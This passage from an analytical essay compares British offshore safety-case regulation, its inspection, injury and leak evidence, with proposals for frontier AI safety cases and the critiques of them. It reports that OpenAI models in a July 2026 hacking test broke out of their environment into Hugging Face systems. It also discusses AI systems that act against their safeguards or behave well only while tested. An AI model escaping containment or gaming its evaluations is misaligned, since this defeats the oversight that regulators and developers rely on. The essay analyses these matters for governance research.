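Leveson also claimed that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that the published North Sea figures did not support her claim. HSE's own inspectors provided stronger evidence against the British regime.

Between 2004 and 2007 HSE ran Key Programme 3 (KP3), a survey of how well companies maintained their offshore installations. Offshore Technology reported that inspectors visited about 100 of the roughly 250 installations in British waters. According to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*, teams of three, two of them specialists, marked each topic red for a major failing, amber for an isolated failure or incomplete system, and green for compliance.

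At more than half of the sites, the plant was in poor condition. Inspectors found backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance, according to SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009). Steinzor stresses that the ventilation systems meant to keep gas out of the crew's refuge failed to some degree in 64 per cent of tests. Managers also relied too much on theoretical risk assessments to make up for degraded equipment. When companies protested that the neglected equipment was not critical to safety, the inspectors answered that its decay could still make a major accident worse.

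These installations could not legally operate without an accepted safety case, so KP3 is direct evidence that acceptance does not keep equipment in working order. KP3 included no American platforms and none from before the regime began, so it cannot show whether prescriptive rules would have done better. The regulator also sent specialists aboard to test whether the controls worked, as Hopkins wanted regulators to do. SHP reported that by 2009 the industry had made good progress but still had work to do.

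The problem has lasted. *Process safety leadership of offshore operators* (HSE, 2025) recalls that the regulator warned companies about stagnating performance in 2018. *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (HSE, 2025) reports that inspectors were still finding serious failings in how companies isolate equipment from oil and gas. The training firm Astutis, summarising HSE's figures for 2024, says that inspectors gave 30 per cent of the topics they assessed a rating of poor or worse, in a year with no deaths.

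### Deaths and injuries

The National Commission was impressed by its finding that, from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died more than four times as often per hour worked as those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both.

Steinzor answered with figures from the International Association of Drilling Contractors, a trade association whose members report injuries voluntarily and without an audit. Dividing its counts by the hours worked gives these rates:

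| Cases per million hours worked | US 2007 | Europe 2007 | US 2009 | Europe 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded injuries and deaths | 6.8 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Injuries that kept a worker off work | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Injuries that led to restricted duties | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

European waters had somewhat fewer recorded cases than American waters but more injuries that kept people off work. Steinzor concluded that the two records were closer than advocates of safety cases implied. Some of the difference may arise because American contractors put more injured workers on restricted duties. Combining the last two rows makes the rates for 2009 almost equal. The table omits 2008 because the American categories for that year do not add up to their stated total.

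Deaths are harder for employers to reclassify. Over the three years, the contractors reported five deaths in American waters and one in European waters. That ratio is consistent with the National Commission's, but one more death in European waters would have halved it. European waters also include Norway's, where the law does not require a British-style safety case, so neither comparison isolates the effect of safety cases.

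Even perfect injury figures would mostly measure everyday hazards rather than the risk of a major accident. Handrails and better boots can reduce injuries from slips on an oily deck, but they will not stop a gas explosion. Hopkins notes that companies often had very low injury rates before a major accident. He also cites international regulators' data for 2007 to 2009, in which Norway reported about twice the American rate of injuries but lower rates of death and of lost well control. Steinzor accepted that routine injuries are a poor proxy for disaster, though she thought years of neglect make a disaster foreseeable.

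### Leaks as a warning sign

Unintended releases of oil and gas are a better indicator, because a leak often comes before a fire or explosion. According to Hopkins, significant and major releases in British waters fell by at least half after the safety case regulations of 1992, although the European Commission thought progress had stalled by about 2006. Other estimates vary widely. Robin Pitblado of DNV told the Los Angeles Times that major leaks had fallen tenfold in a decade. An industry representative told Offshore Technology that big releases had dropped from 20 a year to four or five. Another person in the same coverage said leaks were rising.

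Major releases have since become rare. The trade body Offshore Energies UK (OEUK) reported in *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025) that 2024 was the fifth year in a row without one, although injury rates rose that year. British installations had 67 releases of all sizes in 2025, down from 92 in 2024, according to HSE's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026). Most of the fall was in incidents that only the European directive required companies to report. Without those, the count fell from 62 to 56.

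The run without a major release ended on 22 February 2026, when 500 kilograms of hydraulic oil escaped on Piper B, the successor to Piper Alpha. It was one of 17 releases in the first three months of the year, two fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to provisional figures in HSE's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026*.

The long decline in serious leaks is the best statistical evidence for the British reforms as a whole. It is weaker evidence for safety cases in particular, because Britain changed its regulator and replaced most of its detailed rules in the same years, and industry practice might have improved anyway. The raw counts are also not adjusted for the number of installations operating.

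### Why rare disasters make proof hard

In 2006 researchers working for HSE studied Britain's onshore safety case regime, which had applied to major hazard sites since 1999. They compared the rate of major accidents before and after the regime began, and found "no direct evidence" that it was reducing the risk. They wrote that they would not expect a statistically robust effect, because major accidents are so rare. The study therefore doesn't show whether the regime worked.

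Offshore figures have the same weakness. Pitblado, in a calculation that Hopkins reports, counted two North Sea disasters with large loss of life in the 1980s, the Alexander L. Kielland and Piper Alpha. Two in eight years would suggest about six in the next 25, and there were none. But the eight-year period begins and ends with a disaster, which inflates the earlier rate and therefore the number expected later.

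Pitblado and Hopkins both considered the numbers too small to rely on. If the count starts in 1965, soon after exploration began, two disasters in the first 25 years would suggest about two in the next 25. But even if safety had not improved, the chance of seeing none in the second period would be e⁻², or about one in seven, assuming such disasters happen independently at a steady rate.

After Macondo, the European Commission proposed requiring safety cases in all member states. It estimated that safety cases had halved the risk of a major accident in Britain, but it based the figure on a fall in injuries and deaths. Although Hopkins supported safety cases, he called the estimate largely a guess.

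This mattered in Washington, where the White House expected agencies to justify new rules by weighing costs against benefits. Hopkins argued that nobody could calculate the benefits of safety cases properly and that the government should consider other values. For example, he said, potential polluters should pay for prevention, and society regards a hundred deaths in one accident as far worse than a hundred separate deaths.

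Those are good reasons to want fewer disasters, but they do not show that safety cases reduce their number. Hopkins relied on expert opinion for that claim, including that of Wilkinson, who had helped to build the British system. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review for HSE by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases improve how companies identify and control hazards, and mixed views on whether they improve safety culture.

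### Is "prescriptive versus performance" the right division?

The National Academies object that "prescriptive" and "performance" are confused categories, because people disagree about which rules belong in each. They instead classify a rule by whether it requires an action or a result, and whether it applies to one component or the whole system.

| | Required action | Required result |
|---|---|---|
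| One component | Fit a particular type of valve | A blowout preventer must be able to seal the well |
| Whole system | Run a SEMS programme, or prepare a safety case | Reduce risk to ALARP, or pay for the damage from a spill |

SEMS and the safety case, which the American debate treated as rivals, belong in the same category. Steinzor's alternative combines required equipment with liability for the result, but includes no duty to analyse the whole installation beforehand. In wording much like ALARP, American regulations also require operators to use recognised engineering practices that reduce risk to the "lowest practicable level". For production in 1,000 feet of water or more, operators must also submit a Deep Water Operations Plan, which the Academies describe as akin to a safety case.

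The Academies see drawbacks in both the North Sea and the American approach. North Sea regulators review a company's safety management before work starts, which can be a heavy burden on them. American regulators do not, so a deficient SEMS programme may be discovered only in an audit, held every three years, or after a major failure.

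## Safety cases for frontier AI: the use of the offshore precedent and the objections

Researchers who want safety cases for frontier AI cite the offshore industry, but few of them rely on it heavily. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) is one of the two early proposals on which most later work builds. Its leading examples are nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars. It lists offshore installations with onshore petrochemical plants, nuclear sites and railways, as places where a regulator must approve a safety case before a company may build or operate.

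They draw on the American offshore debate mainly through Hopkins, whom they cite on the high salaries that a regulator may have to pay. They also cite him, Leveson and the Nimrod review for the point that safety cases need a capable reviewer, which they call a core lesson from other industries. They write that there is hardly any empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

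Other proposals rely less on the offshore precedent. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), the other early proposal, cites the method's use in six British industries. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, took its definition of a safety case from a Ministry of Defence standard (*Safety cases at AISI*). The explainer *Safety Cases Explained* uses the approval of aircraft as its example. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for binding regulation in June 2026, he drew analogies with cars, aviation and medicines (Quartz, 2026). The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, before the offshore industry had them.

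### What an AI safety case would contain

Many frontier developers already have a safety framework, a company-wide policy that lists dangerous capabilities and commits the developer to safeguards once a model reaches them. A safety case would apply that policy to one system. It would also have to explain why following the policy keeps the risk acceptable.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a hypothetical model that anyone with a free account can use. It relies on an "inability argument", in which the developer defines unacceptable risk, works out which capabilities a model would need to cause that much harm, and presents test results showing that the model lacks them. The safety case expires, and the developer must write a new one, after about a year of improvements in how people prompt and equip the model, or after substantial further training.

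For a model that does have dangerous capabilities, Clymer and colleagues wrote, a developer could instead argue that safeguards would stop the model from doing harm, that the model reliably behaves well even when it could do harm, or that other trustworthy AI systems have judged it safe. They proposed that the developer examine each component separately, such as an AI agent and the program that monitors its output, and then look for ways the components could cause harm together. Cullen had complained that prescriptive rules handled such interactions badly.

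Inability arguments are the only ones with reasonably established methods, and they stop working as models improve. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those available then. It planned to publish partial sketches instead, so that others could look for flaws. In a later post, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues judged that safety cases were, for the moment, most useful for decisions inside companies.

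An incident in July 2026 weakened the inability argument. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models broke out of the test environment and into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. A developer could hardly base a safety case for those models on their inability to carry out a cyberattack.

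### Safety cases against specific rules

Buhl and colleagues compare safety cases with detailed rules on several points that also divided Americans after Macondo:

| | Specific rules | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | May go out of date and lock in poor practice | Developers can change their methods as models change |
| Who must find the safe practice | The regulator, which usually knows less | The developer, which usually knows more |
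| Transparency | Usually public and short enough for outsiders to check | May be confidential, long and technical |
| Consistency | Inspectors can apply the same test to everyone | Much depends on the reviewer's judgement |
| Capture | Industry can lobby while officials write the rules | Reviewers have room for favours and may come to rely on industry for expertise |

They think neither prescriptive rules nor safety cases are better in general. Safety cases suit an industry in which experts cannot say which precautions work, rules are slow to change, and companies know far more than the regulator. The case for them is stronger if the danger is high and only a few rich companies have to comply. They argue that most of these conditions probably hold for frontier AI, but are less certain about the level of danger because experts disagree about it.

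The offshore objection about staffing applies differently to frontier AI because there are so few companies. Steinzor based her staffing estimate on some 3,500 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. A regulator could examine all their major releases with far fewer people than HSE employs offshore, although it would have to compete with the laboratories for the same experts.

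Safety cases for frontier AI are also harder to review because the field has little settled good practice. HSE can compare an offshore safety case with current good practice before anyone calculates a risk. A reviewer of an AI safety case may find the developer's argument unconvincing and still be unable to name the precaution that a competent company would have taken.

### A target of 1 in 10 million

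The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a numerical objective that the yearly chance of the system causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people must be below 1 in 10 million. The British offshore ceiling of 1 in 1,000 a year measures something different, the chance that one particular worker dies rather than the chance of an event of a certain size, whoever dies in it. The AI figure is ten thousand times smaller, but this does not mean that the objective is ten thousand times stricter.

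Suppose a platform has 120 workers and its only hazard is an explosion that would kill them all, with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. Each worker faces exactly the maximum tolerable risk. If the platform had 1,200 workers instead, the explosion would kill ten times as many people, but each worker's risk would be the same, so the platform would still meet a limit on individual risk.

The AI objective also has gaps. It does not distinguish an event that kills 1,000 people from one that kills a billion, and it excludes an event that kills 999. It applies to each system separately, so ten systems that each barely met it could together produce a risk of about 1 in a million.

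Nobody could confirm such a figure from experience. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10 million per system-year, a regulator would need about 30 million system-years without a disaster, because at that rate the chance of seeing none in that time is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. The figure would have to come from an argument about how a disaster could happen and what would prevent it. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use broad qualitative goals, or substitutes such as limits on capability.

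### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce the risks of frontier AI to an acceptable level, and make the requirements more specific as good practice emerges. A few requirements could be specific from the start, such as the categories of information that developers must report about their models. Regulators would watch closely how developers met the principles, perhaps from permanent desks in the developers' offices, and might require a safety case before each new frontier system went into use.

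British offshore regulation moved from detailed rules to goals, the opposite of the order Schuett and colleagues propose for AI. They acknowledge that American nuclear regulation made the same move. Setting goals before detailed rules still makes sense for a young technology, because Britain's early offshore rules arrived years late and AI changes much faster than drilling did.

The drawback is that regulators have the most discretion when they know the least. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Both may be true, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. But a reviewer who knows too little will approve bad practices, as Hopkins feared would happen with safety cases if the regulator was not competent. For this reason, Schuett and colleagues want governments to build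 expertise urgently. They also accept that relying more on rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

### Adversaries

Buck Shlegeris, who researches how to contain AI systems that may be untrustworthy, thinks the comparison with other industries is misleading. In *Buck's Shortform*, a page of his comments, he argued that safety engineering mostly deals with the complexity of the machines people build, whereas the risks that AI companies want to cover with safety cases come from adversaries, who may be human users or the AI systems themselves. He wrote that attempts to adapt safety cases to adversaries are still experimental.

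Layered protection makes an accident very unlikely only if the safeguards fail independently. Unlike escaping gas, a human attacker searches for a way past all of them, and a capable AI system working against its safeguards could do so too. Such a system might also behave well during the tests that supply the evidence for its safety case.

Adam Scholl replied in the same thread that people do not yet know how to prevent AI systems from becoming adversarial, but that alignment research exists to find out. He saw the problem as a missing skill rather than a feature of the field, as Shlegeris had. Shlegeris conceded that he had taken adversarial AI for granted, though Scholl's reply does not resolve the problem of human attackers. A commenter called Orpheus16 defended safety cases on other grounds, arguing that if companies had to show that risks were below an acceptable level, they would have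 reason to do more safety research and less reason to race each other. Shlegeris answered that industries with high-stakes adversaries do not generally work this way, so advocates should not present the idea as standard practice.

He is right that the North Sea offers no evidence that a safety case can deal with an opponent. That doesn't mean a regulator should stop asking for the argument, because the regulator learns something important when a developer cannot explain how its safeguards would survive a determined attack.

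Another commenter, Seth Herd, made nearly this point. He wanted safety cases to be required because he thought they would be easy to make for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, the models current at the time, but impossible for far more capable AI without real advances in alignment. Shlegeris doubted that companies could be made to wait, partly because of international competition. Offshore regulators can make companies wait more easily, because the oil in a licence area stays there while the company waits for permission to drill, whereas an AI developer that waits may lose its lead.

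### Capture and the national interest

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in the thread to the discretion that safety cases give officials. A law can list what companies must do, or it can require a safety case and let the regulator decide what is good enough. Under the second kind of law, a regulator that cares little about the worst threats can overlook them, and politicians can pressure one that does care. Ngo imagined politicians saying, "find a reason to approve this safety case, it's in the national interest".

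Prescriptive rules did not protect MMS from pressure, and governments can rewrite rules, as the Arctic drilling proposal of August 2026 shows. Buhl and colleagues also think lobbyists may find it easier to influence rulemaking than the review of individual cases. But Interior had to publish its Arctic proposal and take comments on it. If a regulator accepted a weak safety case in private, outsiders might never learn that it had lowered its standard.

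Ngo's objection is therefore strongest where safety cases are secret, as Steinzor complained they were in Britain. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators publish guidance on how they review safety cases, explain individual decisions and submit to audits. These measures would expose secret favouritism but would be less effective against a government that openly put the national interest ahead of the safety case.

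### Criticism from safety engineers

Specialists in safety assurance, the field from which AI researchers borrowed the method, object that the researchers have adopted too little of it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that most AI safety cases are meant to show that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found nothing unacceptable. In established practice, engineers begin the safety case during design and update it until the system is retired. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe to use because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and tests are only part of the evidence.

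They cite the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 as an example of the legal structure that supports safety cases in other industries and that frontier AI lacks. They add that if AI researchers adopt none of the methods that made safety cases useful in those industries, their record gives no reason to use safety cases for AI.

Their alternative starts from hazards. If a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, the developer first tries to remove the hazard, for instance by taking dangerous material out of the training data. It cannot remove the hazard completely, so it also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds further safeguards. It then records the remaining risk, and a named person or body must accept that risk or do more to reduce it.

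For the last step, Feakins and colleagues use ALARP. They note that even a negligible chance of human extinction might seem to carry infinite weight in a risk assessment, and they think ALARP eases this problem because a developer may stop when further precautions would be grossly disproportionate. It is hard to see how it does, because in the offshore calculation the most a company must spend rises with the value of the deaths averted. If that value is infinite, no precaution is too expensive. Someone would first have to put a finite value on the catastrophe or set a separate upper limit on its probability.

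Some of their criticism also applies more to Clymer and colleagues, who concentrate on the decision to deploy a model, than to Buhl and colleagues. Buhl and colleagues tell developers to start the safety case during development and revise it after release, although Feakins and colleagues find their treatment brief. The York researchers also object to turning successful safety arguments into fixed standards, since safety cases exist to allow flexibility. Offshore regulators, however, use safety cases alongside standards, as the British codes and Norwegian guidelines show. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) tries to apply the established norms of safety cases, such as traceable claims and attention to context, to the new hazards of frontier AI.

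Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*, has a more basic worry, that writing a safety case puts researchers in the position of arguing that a model is safe, with "bad epistemic effects". Leveson had made much the same point about engineers. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. Clymer and colleagues propose that a second party write a "risk case" against the system, but the York researchers point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. That decision is little evidence against using the two together, because the inventors of risk cases had meant them to replace safety cases.

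### Who could refuse a safety case in late 2026

No AI law or commitment in force in December 2026 gives a regulator both a safety case to judge and the power to refuse it, as British law does for HSE offshore.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but no official has to accept a framework before a model is released. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes to go further than California and New York by requiring regular public risk reports and review by at least one independent evaluator, though a bad review would embarrass a developer without blocking a release.

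The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. This arrangement resembles SEMS more than a safety case regime, because the companies do not have to persuade a regulator before work begins.

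The European Union comes closer. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also promise to send a report on each such model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, before putting it on the market. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, so it serves much of the purpose of a safety case. Companies can release a model without the Office approving the report, but the Commission can intervene afterwards and, if necessary, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the Office. The institute adds that recent assessments have found American state laws poorly suited to such events.

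Several American proposals would give the government power to refuse permission to AI developers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. That power would apply earlier than offshore-style safety cases usually do in AI proposals, because training happens before there is a finished model to test. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

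Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A duty of care could supply the general duty that Hopkins thought American offshore law lacked in practice. Whether it would do so depends on how strictly the final text defines the duty and who enforces it.

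The rule for late reviews matters as much as the regulator's formal powers. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed American framework under which a federal evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have to test each frontier model before release. The evaluator could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead, so an understaffed evaluator would in effect permit releases it had not finished testing. In Britain, by contrast, an offshore company has to wait while its safety case is under review.
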